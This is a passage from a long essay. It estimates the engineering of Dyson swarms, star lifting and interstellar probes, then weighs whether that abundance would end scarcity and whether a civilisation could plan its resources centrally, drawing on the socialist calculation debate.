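A reader can check the result by hand. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, and the first array supplies 3 gigawatts. A tenth of that power, at 9 megajoules per kilogram, lifts about 33 kilograms a second, or 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that material, at 3.9 kilograms per square metre, makes about 670 square kilometres of mirrors. If the area grows several-hundredfold in each five-year cycle, about six cycles are enough to surround the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, the process takes 31 years, and most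 of Mercury's mass leaves in the last four.

More pessimistic assumptions change the estimate surprisingly little. If the swarm's area grew only tenfold every five years, building it would take a little over eighty years. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes as much energy as the Sun emits in about 80 minutes, so energy is not the obstacle either. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) also gives a timescale of decades for building a swarm from Mercury.

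Heat is a more serious objection. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that the core would need cooling, but on their assumptions nine-tenths of the power sent to Mercury goes to refining and losses, and most of that becomes heat. During the last four years, the heat would exceed a billion watts per square metre of the planet's surface, roughly twenty times what the surface of the Sun radiates and enough to boil the rock. Builders could waste less power, refine the material in orbit and spread out enormous radiators. But even if only 1 per cent of the power became heat on the ground, and the machines there could work at 700 °C, the planet would need more than a thousand years to shed that heat without extra radiators. That delay is negligible on a cosmic timescale, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to debate the project while it is happening.

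A Dyson swarm might not require dismantling a planet. Dyson's original version would use about the mass of Jupiter, but *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) puts the minimum for a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun at about 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms, less than a thousandth of Mercury's mass. Sunlight would push away anything lighter than 0.8 grams per square metre, because its pressure would exceed the pull of the Sun's gravity. Whether to dismantle Mercury is therefore a design choice, and people who want to keep the planet could ask for thinner collectors.

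The builders might also want to keep the Earth habitable, and whoever sets the collectors' orbits would also set the climate for everyone still living there. Solar cells work best when cool, which favours placing them far from the Sun, but collectors outside the Earth's orbit would send some of their heat back inwards. Thompson, in *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, reports that a large sphere of this kind would warm the planet by 140 degrees. As a compromise, Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, proposes a partial swarm at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would turn 4 per cent of the Sun's output into electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees, but would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40 per cent of the mass of Mercury. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would block the Earth's visible sunlight unless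 its operators left a gap.

### Collisions and upkeep

To catch light going in every direction, a swarm needs orbits tilted at every angle, and circular orbits of the same size around the same star always cross. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, worked out what would happen if the operators stopped steering. For collectors on random orbits, the average time before one of them hits another is roughly

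collision time ≈ (orbital period ÷ fraction of the sky covered) × (thickness of the swarm ÷ its radius).

Collectors at the Earth's distance orbit once a year, so in a swarm thick enough to cover the whole sky, each one would suffer a collision within months. The pieces would smash into other collectors at tens of kilometres a second, producing more pieces. In Lacki's simplified simulation, the characteristic time for this cascade is about two days. The cascade grinds the swarm to dust, which sunlight then blows out of the system.

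Lacki suggests replacing random orbits with nested circular belts, each a little wider and more tilted than the one inside it, so that no two cross. But the planets would slowly pull the belts out of shape. Jupiter's gravity can turn a tilted circular orbit into a long, thin one and back again, and Lacki estimates that it would destroy an untended swarm at the Earth's distance in a few hundred thousand years. Uneven heating by sunlight would also nudge each collector differently. A sparse ring system of a few hundred Earth-sized objects would last longer, with around a million years between collisions even on random orbits, though that is still very short compared with the life of the Sun.

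Lacki considers two ways a civilisation could make its swarm last. The first is to remove the planets that disturb it. Taking the Earth apart would use a few days of the Sun's output, and throwing Jupiter out of the system would use decades of it. Lacki finds this prospect troubling, because a civilisation that did it around every star and then died out would leave a galaxy with no planets on which life could start again. The second, gentler way is constant steering. Lacki estimates that collectors could cancel the disturbances in a system like ours by pushing against sunlight, provided they corrected small errors before these grew. Robots would also have to repair or recycle broken collectors for millions of years.

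Other designs need less steering. *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (McInnes, 2025) found that even a rigid shell can hold its position if it encloses the smaller of two bodies that orbit each other, though a shell around a single star, such as the Sun, cannot. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) studied reflectors so light that the pressure of sunlight holds them up against gravity. A few such reflectors on their own would drift away after any nudge, because both forces weaken with distance at the same rate. In a dense cloud, however, the inner reflectors shade the outer ones, so a reflector that drifts outwards receives less light and falls back, while one that drifts inwards receives more and rises.

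Such a cloud would have few collisions because nothing in it would orbit. It would also survive the Sun's slow brightening by expanding slightly. However, McInnes's model is idealised, and he found that scattered light could destabilise the cloud's outer edge. *Dust to Dust* (Lacki 2026) calls hovering reflectors an elegant solution but warns that they could lose their balance if they tilted or their surfaces wore out.

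An orbiting swarm needs traffic control for as long as it exists, because one careless or hostile operator could start a cascade of collisions that destroyed everyone's collectors. If the swarm had many owners, they would need common rules and a way to enforce them, much as airlines do. A self-stabilising cloud would need much less enforcement. The engineering therefore requires some lasting form of cooperation, but not a single ruler. Builders who fear central power have a reason to prefer designs that fail slowly.

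### Changing and moving stars

A civilisation with a swarm of solar collectors could then alter its star. In star lifting, the collectors focus power on a small patch of the Sun's surface to drive gas into space. A lighter star burns its fuel more slowly and shines less brightly. This would help the Earth, because the Sun is growing brighter and will make the planet uninhabitable long before it runs out of hydrogen.

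*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* used a standard computer model of stars to simulate removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year from the Sun, or the mass of the Moon every 1,500 years. The Sun's main hydrogen-burning phase lasted only slightly longer, for another 5.1 billion years instead of 4.7 billion. But the time the Earth spends at a comfortable distance rose from 1.7 billion years to 9.2 billion.

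Star lifting would take a modest amount of power for a Type II civilisation. Lifting a kilogram clear of the Sun's gravity takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules, so the programme would use at least 3 × 10²³ watts, or 0.08 per cent of the Sun's output. Over five billion years it would remove about an eighth of the Sun. A century's pause would do no noticeable harm, so the work needs persistence more than constant supervision, but no institution has lasted anywhere near five billion years.

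Moving a star is slower still. The simplest stellar engine, which L. M. Shkadov described in 1987, is a vast mirror that hovers on one side of the star. The mirror reflects light one way, and the star and mirror drift the other way, held together by gravity. McInnes showed that a uniform disc would be unstable but that a mirror with most of its mass in a ring at the edge can be stable. This stable design can accelerate the star by at most L/(3Mc), where L is the star's power output, M its mass and c the speed of light.

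The mirror would accelerate the Sun by about 2 × 10⁻¹³ metres per second squared. After a million years, this would change the Sun's speed by 7 metres per second, about the speed of a bicycle. After a billion years, the change would be about 7 kilometres per second, enough to alter the Sun's path through the galaxy. The mirror would intercept a third of the Sun's light, and if its surface dulled, it could slip out of the stable range. Everyone in the system would travel with the star, and those who disliked the course could only leave or persuade the operators to change it.

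### Six hours of sunlight

Probes can reach other stars without moving the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg argued that a civilisation with a Dyson swarm could send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. Their main subject was why nobody has seen signs of aliens, and they assumed for the sake of argument that humanity has a "collective burning desire" to colonise the universe.

Each probe carries a replicator, which lands on an asteroid and starts building. They set its mass at 30 grams, partly by analogy with living things. An acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak tree, and a few grams of DNA-like storage could hold the instructions. As an upper limit, they used the 500-tonne replicator from Robert Freitas's detailed 1980 design, which relied on much more ordinary engineering.

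Fixed launchers such as electromagnetic guns would accelerate the probes, so each one would need fuel only to stop. Stopping is still very expensive. A rocket that sheds a speed Δv obeys

Δv = c · tanh[(w/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)],

where w measures how fast the exhaust leaves, m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ the mass after it. Because the mass ratio sits inside a logarithm, the fuel requirement explodes as the speed rises. With nuclear fission, braking 30 grams from half the speed of light takes about 31 tonnes. From 80 per cent of the speed of light, it takes 32 million.

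| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass with 30 g replicator | Galaxies in reach | Swarm output needed, 30 g replicators | Swarm output needed, 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

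In calculating these times, Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's light into usable power and that the launchers waste half of that power. To allow for losses on the way, they assume that 40 antimatter probes, or two of the slower ones, are aimed at each galaxy. On arrival, the replicators would build new swarms and send further probes to the stars around them. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that two or three generations could reach almost every star in range.

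Much of the six-hour estimate depends on the 30-gram replicator, which nobody knows how to build. The dust calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that each probe coasts with a frontal area of one square centimetre to avoid hitting grains at great speed. A 35-tonne fission probe that narrow would be about 18 kilometres long, even if it were as dense as uranium. A wider probe would hit more dust, and the number of spares needed grows exponentially with frontal area, so it would need shielding that the plan leaves out.

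The broader conclusion is more robust than the headline figure, because even with 500-tonne replicators the whole campaign would take less than 12,000 years of one star's output. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a civilisation that lasted a million years could supply that energy from small surpluses, without any collective desire to launch the campaign. A minority with a share of the swarm could do the same, and a head start might then matter a great deal. Stopping the probes after launch would be much harder than stopping work on a swarm, because pursuers would have to catch machines already travelling at half the speed of light or more.

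### How far anyone can reach

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so nothing sent from here today can ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the part we can still reach the affectable universe. Its edge is now 16.5 billion light years away, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies, under 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, and the boundary would move if the acceleration turned out not to last.

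A probe that maintains a fraction f of the speed of light can reach f times as far as light can, which puts f³ times as many galaxies in range. At a tenth of light speed, only a thousandth of the affectable universe is in range. Armstrong and Sandberg's totals are lower than Ord's for the same speeds because they counted only bright galaxies and assumed that probes coast, losing speed as space expands. Ord assumes that travellers speed up again along the way.

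Each year of delay in launching probes to other galaxies would put about three of them out of range, only one part in five billion of the total. Ord calculates that waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies and waiting a billion years about 20 per cent. A year of preparation would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of the probes, or the chance of a good outcome, by one part in five billion. Cosmic expansion therefore gives humanity no reason to launch before it has decided what it wants, although rivals who fear losing a race to claim the stars might still see a reason to hurry.

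Ord also extends the Kardashev scale to the affectable universe, whose starlight has a power of about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Kardashev's own scale was narrower than these versions, since, as Lacki notes, it measured the power a civilisation puts into its broadcasts. Starlight may also be a poor guide to the total available energy. Stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. But about 98 per cent of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas between the galaxies that may be too thin to collect.

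A civilisation might get more computing out of the same energy by waiting. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature, and the universe cools as it expands. Ord estimates that in 500 billion years a given amount of energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computing as it can now. He treats this as an upper bound, because hardware may never work at such low temperatures, and he notes that other researchers have questioned the idea.

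A civilisation could not command all this from one place. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will cut off the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together around the Milky Way, from everything else. Contact with the most distant settlements would end much sooner. A probe that goes more than halfway to the edge of the affectable universe can never return or send back a message, even at the speed of light. Only about 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies lie within that distance, so a civilisation that settled them all would never hear from the settlements in about nine-tenths of them.

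## Would abundance on that scale end scarcity?

If ten billion people shared the Sun's output equally, each of them would have nearly two thousand times as much power as all of humanity uses today. Nobody would have to go without food, a home or medicine so that someone else could have them. Whether scarcity would end depends on what people want, how many of them there are, and whether their wants or numbers keep growing.

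### Marx and Keynes on having enough

In *Capital Vol. III*, which Friedrich Engels published from Karl Marx's drafts in 1894, Marx divided life into a realm of necessity, the work people must do to keep themselves alive, and a realm of freedom, where they develop their abilities as an end in itself. The realm of freedom begins only where necessary work ends. Marx expected necessity to remain, and he thought people's wants would grow as society developed, along with the means of satisfying them. But he thought people could bring their dealings with nature under common control, spend as little effort on them as possible and shorten the working day.

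That claim is more cautious than saying scarcity would end. Marx went further in his *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, where he imagined a later stage of communism rich enough to give "to each according to his needs". Even that would cover only needs, not every wish, so somebody would have to decide which wishes count as needs.

The British economist John Maynard Keynes tried to draw that line in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever the situation of other people, from relative needs, which we feel only if satisfying them makes us superior to others. He accepted that relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living, but he thought absolute needs could be met and that people would then prefer to spend their energy on other things. He predicted that living standards in the leading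 countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and that a fifteen-hour week would be enough to satisfy most people's habit of working. The "economic problem" might then be solved, or nearly so, provided there were no important wars or increase in population.

Keynes was roughly right about how much rich countries would grow but wrong about how far working hours would fall. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* points out that hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since. The lack of further decline is partly a failure of distribution, so it doesn't prove that ordinary people's wants have no limit.

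Keynes also mocked people who can never stop accumulating. He wrote that such a man does not love his cat, or even his cat's kittens, but only the kittens' kittens, and so on for ever. A civilisation that used every new solar collector to build more collectors would have the same problem. It could own most of a star's light and still have none left for anything else.

### What more production cannot supply

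Some things stay scarce however much a society produces. The economist Fred Hirsch named them positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), but he never defined the term clearly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least for some time. Hirsch's examples include paintings by Old Masters, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. Status symbols also count because they lose their point once everyone has them. Undiscovered holiday spots count too, because crowds ruin them even if the beach stays just as pretty.

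Access to these goods usually depends on how a person ranks against others, for example in income or education. If everyone's income doubles, the same people can still outbid everyone else for the house by the sea. If everyone gets another degree, the people with the most qualifications still get the same number of top jobs, but everyone has spent longer studying. Hirsch therefore thought that growth could leave people competing harder for the same goods. The abstract of Hirsch's *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* states that no amount of growth can satisfy the desires for distinction, exclusive access and leadership.

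Many economists instead use Robert Frank's definition, on which a good is positional if its value depends heavily on comparison with similar goods. But on Hirsch's account, Tyssedal points out, people would compete for fixed goods even if nobody cared about status. The dispute over whether to dismantle Mercury, for example, could arise without envy on either side, because there is only one Mercury.

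Advanced technology would make some of Hirsch's goods plentiful. Machines might copy a Rembrandt atom by atom, and a simulated coastline could have room for everyone. The copy would satisfy someone who loves the picture, but not someone who wants the canvas Rembrandt touched. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that first place in a contest would remain scarce even if people could turn a mountain into candy.

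*Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016) objects that Hirsch never shows why this is a problem to solve rather than a fact of life to accept. The objection is convincing for trophies and holiday homes, because a person who misses out on one still has a comfortable life and can enter a different contest. It is much less convincing for political power. More habitats would create more mayors, but only one person or body can have the final say over a given decision, and the losers have to live with the result.

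### Two limits to growth

Scarcity could also return because demand keeps growing. Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, worked out what would happen if the world economy kept growing at 2 per cent a year, which is slower than its recent rate. After 8,200 years it would be

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times its present size. The Milky Way contains at most about 5 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, so every atom in it would have to support about six economies as large as today's. Nobody could fetch more atoms from other galaxies in that time, and most of the Milky Way itself would still be out of reach.

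Economies can grow by finding better uses for the same material, but Karnofsky argues in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* that this has limits too. He uses a deliberately absurd example. Suppose the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy becomes a person who enjoys a whole year of such seconds. At 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would reach even that total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's figure is 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, which adds little more than a century.) Another 1,200 years of growth at the same rate would require each of those perfect years to become 20 billion times better.

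Karnofsky does not claim to have proved this impossible, but he thinks growth is far more likely to slow down, collapse, or speed up and reach its limits much sooner. An economy that doubled every year could keep doing so for at most about 250 years. If growth stopped at a trillion times the economy's present size, everyone could still live in comfort. But once the total stopped rising, nobody could get more without someone else getting less. Energy would then be a positional good in Hirsch's sense.

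The other limit comes from the speed of light. If a civilisation expands at light speed in every direction, the volume it has reached after t years is

V = (4/3)π(ct)³,

so its resources grow at a yearly rate of 3/t. That is 3 per cent after 100 years, 1 per cent after 300 and a tenth of a per cent after 3,000. A population that keeps growing at 1 per cent a year must eventually outrun them. Slower ships do not change the formula for the rate, because the speed cancels out, but they do leave the civilisation with a much smaller volume.

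Suppose a civilisation already uses all of the Sun's power and spreads through space with about four stars in every thousand cubic light years, as there are near the Sun. If its power use grew by 1 per cent a year and every star were as bright as the Sun, by year 300 it would have reached far more stars than it needed. It would run short after about 1,850 years, when it would need roughly a hundred million stars. The shortage would actually come sooner, because most stars are dimmer than the Sun and the Milky Way is a fairly thin disc.

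In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) start from today's energy use and assume that a civilisation expands only as fast as its growing demand requires. They calculate when the civilisation would have to travel faster than light to keep up. This happens at a radius of 3c/r, where c is the speed of light and r is the yearly growth rate.

| Growth in energy use a year | Radius at the limit | Years from today |
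|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 light years | 4,360 |
| 3% | 100 light years | 1,340 |
| 15% | 20 light years | 240 |

The last row uses their figure for how fast AI's electricity use has grown over the past five years. Faster growth leads to a smaller territory because the civilisation needs to expand at light speed while it is still close to home.

McInnes called this boundary the light cage in 2002. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) summarises his argument that a civilisation that reaches the boundary either collapses or agrees to check its growth. But if families owned their resources separately, those that grew fastest might instead become poorer while the others stayed rich.

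Human population growth may never reach the light-speed limit on interstellar settlement. In 1975, the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner assumed that population would keep growing at 2 per cent a year and calculated that settlement would hit the limit around the year 2500. Growth has slowed a great deal since then. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) revisited his calculation using projections for the population in 2100. It found that most reasonable models put the limit around ten thousand years away, and that models with a falling population never reach it.

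Reassuring averages can hide small groups that behave differently. Mullan and Haqq-Misra warn that "renegade" groups with slightly higher growth can come to dominate a population. If one person in a million belonged to a group that grew by 1 per cent a year while everyone else's numbers stayed constant, the group would be as large as the rest of the population after about 1,400 years. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves far faster than people can raise children, so human birth rates are weak evidence of how they would behave. Keynes's condition about population would then have to hold for every group for as long as abundance was supposed to last.

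### Wants without a ceiling

The best argument that abundance would be enough is that most wants have limits. A person can eat only so much, and a second house adds less to their life than the first, while a hundredth adds almost nothing. If everyone's wants were like this and the population were stable, a small fraction of one star's power would satisfy them all.

Even abundance on that scale may not satisfy the desire to go on living. A mind running on a computer would need energy for every year of thought, so doubling its usable energy could double its lifespan. The owner of a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times longer than the owner of one, or create a thousand times as many other minds. Inequality between them would then be more serious than a difference in luxuries, because the poorer owner would die sooner.

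A human brain uses about 20 watts. At that rate, ten billion years of the Milky Way's starlight could in principle power a single mind for about 5 × 10⁴⁵ years, although nobody knows how to store energy or keep a computer working for anything like that long. It is therefore hard to sympathize with someone who complains of having only one galaxy. But people who live to eighty today do not usually think it is fair to die at that age just because their ancestors died at forty.

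The link between galaxies and lifespan is also physically weak, because cosmic expansion will cut most galaxies off from one another. A person with a thousand galaxies could not use them all to extend one life unless machines gathered the fuel first. They could more easily support a thousand separate populations. The argument from numbers is therefore stronger than the argument from lifespan, and it applies to unselfish people too. Someone who believes that every additional happy life makes the universe better will have a use for every star, even if they want little for themselves.

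Bostrom considers several of these open-ended wants in *Deep Utopia* (2024), including costly ways of extending life, unlimited altruism and the wish to outrank other people. He also argues that a utopia would need global coordination to stop population growth from consuming its surplus. Most of the book, however, is about what would give life meaning in a post-instrumental society whose members could also reshape human nature. A related puzzle, according to a review of the book, is whether very long lives and enormous populations would use up everything interesting. If so, the demand for extra years might have a limit.

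People who could reshape their own natures could also change how much they want. A society might make itself permanently content with a thousandth of its star's energy output, and for its members scarcity would be over. But those who refused the change would still want more, and would have a reason to claim whatever the others left unused.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the question is well posed. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, he argues that creatures like present-day humans are unlikely to stay rich, peaceful and in control for long in a world with far more capable beings. He adds that Bostrom writes for people who share his values, more or less, and has little to say to those who care about honour, conquest or having vast numbers of descendants. That omission matters because extra resources would be least likely to satisfy those desires.

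### Four futures

Even if goods were plentiful, a few people might control them. In *Four Futures*, an essay for the American socialist magazine Jacobin, Peter Frase imagines that machines do all the necessary work. He then varies whether resources are abundant and whether people live as equals or under an elite.

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism: people take what they need and work only because they enjoy it | Rentism: owners charge everyone else for the right to use their designs |
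| **Scarcity** | Socialism: people share limited resources under a democratic plan | Exterminism: the rich no longer need the poor and may kill them |

Rentism is the most important case for anyone who hopes abundance will settle politics by itself. Frase borrows the replicator from *Star Trek*, a machine that can make any object on demand. If a company owns the patent on the machine and the design of every object, people must pay a fee each time they make a cup of tea, even though the tea costs almost nothing to produce. The arrangement has an economic flaw because people without jobs have no money for fees. Frase also asks why the owners would bother charging when they could replicate anything they wanted. One of his answers is that they would be protecting their status and their power over others, which a replicator can't make.

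Frase's communist future has hierarchies too. He cites Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, where goods are free but people compete for reputation scores. Frase hopes that different sorts of esteem would remain separate, so that a famous musician could not turn applause into political influence. The novel is a discouraging example, because people with high scores get to run things and popular people find it easier to become more popular.

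Frase admits that his four societies are simplified, and that real ones would fall somewhere in between and could move from one type to another. A society that kept growing would eventually slide from abundance into scarcity, and what happened next would depend on whether its members were still equals. If they were, he suggests giving everyone an income as a right, to spend on permits to use energy and materials. People could trade the permits, but a government would still have to decide the limit on total use. Frase expects that decision to set regions against one another, the living against later generations, and people who want to consume more now against those who want to conserve.

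## Could a civilisation plan the use of its resources in common?

Frase's government would only have to limit the total use of energy and materials, because people could trade permits among themselves. A civilisation that owned everything in common and had no markets would also have to decide who gets each tonne of silicon, and for what. In the socialist calculation debate, economists have argued for a century about whether anyone could do this well.

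Planners would have to agree on what a plan should achieve, get honest information to base it on, and calculate it. Faster computers help mainly with the calculation.

### Choosing without prices

The debate began when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued that planners without market prices could not compare costs. He accepted that a community could decide which finished goods it wanted, since it needs no calculation to see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800. The difficulty, he argued, was with the goods used to make other goods. To decide whether to build a railway, for example, planners must weigh the iron, coal, machines and labour it would use against the savings in transport. They cannot subtract tonnes of iron from hours of work, so they need a common unit, which prices provide in a market. But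 if the community owns all the iron and machines, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market price.

Mises considered using hours of labour in place of prices and rejected the idea. Suppose two goods each take ten hours of work, including the work of extracting their raw material, but one uses twice as much of that material. If goods were valued by labour alone, the two would be valued equally, even if the material were running out.

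In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could have prices without private owners. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) summarises his scheme. A planning board announces a price for every input. Factory managers must treat these prices as fixed, choose the cheapest way of producing, and expand output until the last unit costs as much to make as it sells for. If they ask for more copper than there is, the board raises the price of copper, and if copper piles up, the board lowers it. After enough rounds, supply should match demand. A weakness is that, until then, the board would have to deal with shortages that could spread from one factory to the next, whereas a market with the wrong price still gives the copper to the highest bidder.

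Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that this approach misunderstood the problem. Finding the best plan would be a matter of logic if planners knew everyone's wants and every available resource, but nobody has all that knowledge. A shipper knows which vessels will sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle this week. Such facts change constantly, and statistics lose them by grouping together things that differ in place and quality. Later writers add tacit knowledge, the skill that people have but cannot put into words.

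Hayek argued that prices let people act on knowledge they do not have. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users all over the world economise, although hardly any of them know why. This is a strong argument for prices, but it does not show that prices include everything people care about. Mises, who also defended prices, gave the example of a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall, where the builder could count the lost tourist trade but not the lost beauty. Mises thought people could simply weigh the beauty separately.

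### How long would the calculation take?

In *The Computer and the Market*, Lange (1967) argued that computers had settled whether planners could do the calculations needed to run an economy. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age, and wrote that a machine could solve his equations "in less than a second". He conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer.

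Cottrell and Cockshott worked out how long the task would take. Suppose people want a certain list of finished goods, d. Making them takes inputs, making those inputs takes further inputs, and so on. If A is a table of how much of each good goes directly into every other, the total output the economy needs is

x = d + Ad + A²d + A³d + …

A plan that meets this condition is balanced, meaning that every factory gets the materials it needs. The Soviet economy had roughly 10 million distinct products, so the full table would have 100 trillion entries. Solving it by the standard direct method on a mid-1980s supercomputer would have taken about 1.5 million years. Adding up about twenty rounds of inputs would have given a good approximation in three years. But nearly all the entries are zero, because most products use few of the others directly. If each product had about a hundred direct inputs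 and the computer skipped the zeros, the approximation would have taken 17 minutes.

Balancing a plan is easier than finding the best one. The 17-minute calculation shows how much steel a given list of goods requires, but not whether people would be better off with a different list or whether factories should make steel another way. The statistician Cosma Shalizi examined this harder problem in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). With n quantities to choose and a similar number of constraints, the best guaranteed computing time for the methods he considered grows roughly as n³·⁵. He generously assumed that a computer could handle 12 million products in one second. But a coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk, so the plan must treat the same product in different places as different goods. With a thousand locations, n is a thousand times larger and the calculation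 takes about 30 billion times as long.

| Task | Number of goods | Computer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced plan, direct method | 10 million | 1980s supercomputer | 1.5 million years |
| Balanced plan, twenty rounds | 10 million | 1980s supercomputer | 3 years |
| Balanced plan, skipping zeros | 10 million | 1980s supercomputer | 17 minutes |
| Best plan | 12 million | Desktop, assumed speed | 1 second |
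| Best plan, 1,000 locations | 12 billion | Desktop, assumed speed | 1,000 years |

Accepting a slightly worse plan saves very little computing time. Calculating the ideal prices and letting people trade does not help either, because finding those prices is about as hard as finding the plan. Shalizi adds that real economies are full of fixed costs. For example, an airline has to fly a whole plane, and half a probe launcher would be of no use to a civilisation. The mathematics that makes the problem manageable at all does not work when there are fixed costs.

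Even so, this obstacle seems the most likely to shrink. Cottrell and Cockshott's method would balance a plan for all 12 billion goods in about two weeks, even on the 1980s machine, if each good still had about a hundred inputs. Better algorithms can also speed up the search for the best plan. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song found a method whose running time grows only as about n²·³⁷. At that rate Shalizi's thousand years would become five months, although so far the method is only of theoretical interest. Planners could also settle for a balanced plan and improve it a little each year.

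### Getting honest information

Faster computers don't improve a plan if the data is false. Soviet managers had good reasons to mislead their planners. A manager who admitted how much his factory could make would get a higher target the next year, and missing a target could ruin his career. Targets also rewarded the wrong things. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planners, observes that a manager judged on quantity does better with ten million defective products than with slightly fewer excellent ones. The review still puts most of the blame on poor allocation.

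Economists have designed rules under which participants do best by reporting honestly, so Shalizi's claim that there is no good mathematical way of dealing with lies is a little too pessimistic. In a Groves mechanism, each participant's payment depends on how its report affects everyone else, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. But such rules work only under particular conditions, including that people value the payments in a simple way, and groups who coordinate their lies can often defeat them.

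Artificial intelligence might help more with knowledge that people are willing to share but cannot easily pass on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, and it can process far more of that data than any human manager. A shopkeeper used to know better than a distant executive which stock was not selling, but Walmart can now learn this from its tills.

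Their model shows when central ownership would then be more efficient. Let λ be the factor by which directing two sites together raises the return on a local manager's extra effort, and α the share of that return, at a single site, that the manager could get without headquarters. Once headquarters can acquire the local knowledge, central ownership is sure to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α.

If managers can achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. If they can achieve half as much alone, coordination must multiply the return by more than 2.5. A swarm of solar collectors might well pass this test, because one badly steered collector can wreck many others. But the model describes companies, which buy at market prices and aim at profit, and a planner for a whole civilisation could rely on neither market prices nor the profit motive.

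*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with markets more directly, in simulated economies with 150 industries. On a scale where lower is better, the planner scored about 0.10 and the two kinds of market about 0.27 and 0.31. The planner also did better in every case where a search program looked for conditions that would make it lose. Fernández Salguero explains that the design favoured the planner, which could use the full table of how industries supply one another, while the market firms could not. In one typical simulated economy, two-fifths of the industries had no firms. The simulation also set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. The experiment therefore shows that the planning software works, but it does not answer Hayek's question about where the table comes from.

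In a fully automated economy, machines would gather the local information that planners need. A sensor on a solar collector can report the collector's condition every second and has no career incentive to misreport it, but whoever controls the collector may still have a reason to make it exaggerate its need for repairs. New knowledge is also harder to collect than existing knowledge, because someone has to create it first. Cottrell and Cockshott suggest an innovation budget, shared between at least two agencies so that an inventor turned down by one can try another. AI could make people less likely to apply for this funding. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which people may stop making the effort to learn if AI advice becomes accurate enough, and society's general knowledge can eventually disappear.

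### Agreeing on the objective

Even with perfect information, a computer can find the best plan only if someone defines "best". Planners have to decide how many towels are worth giving up for another nappy, and make similar trade-offs for every good in every place. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who pioneered this kind of planning, avoided these decisions by fixing the proportions of goods in advance and maximising the total, but someone still has to choose the proportions.

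Companies can plan internally because they have a fairly clear goal, profit. A whole society has no equivalent, and its members disagree. They can't vote on every detail of a plan, because nobody can form an opinion about 12 billion quantities. They might instead vote on a summary or, as Cottrell and Cockshott propose for some major investments, on rival programmes drawn up by teams of experts. Shalizi objects that officials would still have to fill in the details, which depend on values as much as the summary does. A dictator couldn't form a considered view on so many quantities either, so in practice the choices would fall to the dictator's staff, much as Bernal expected power to pass to expert advisers.

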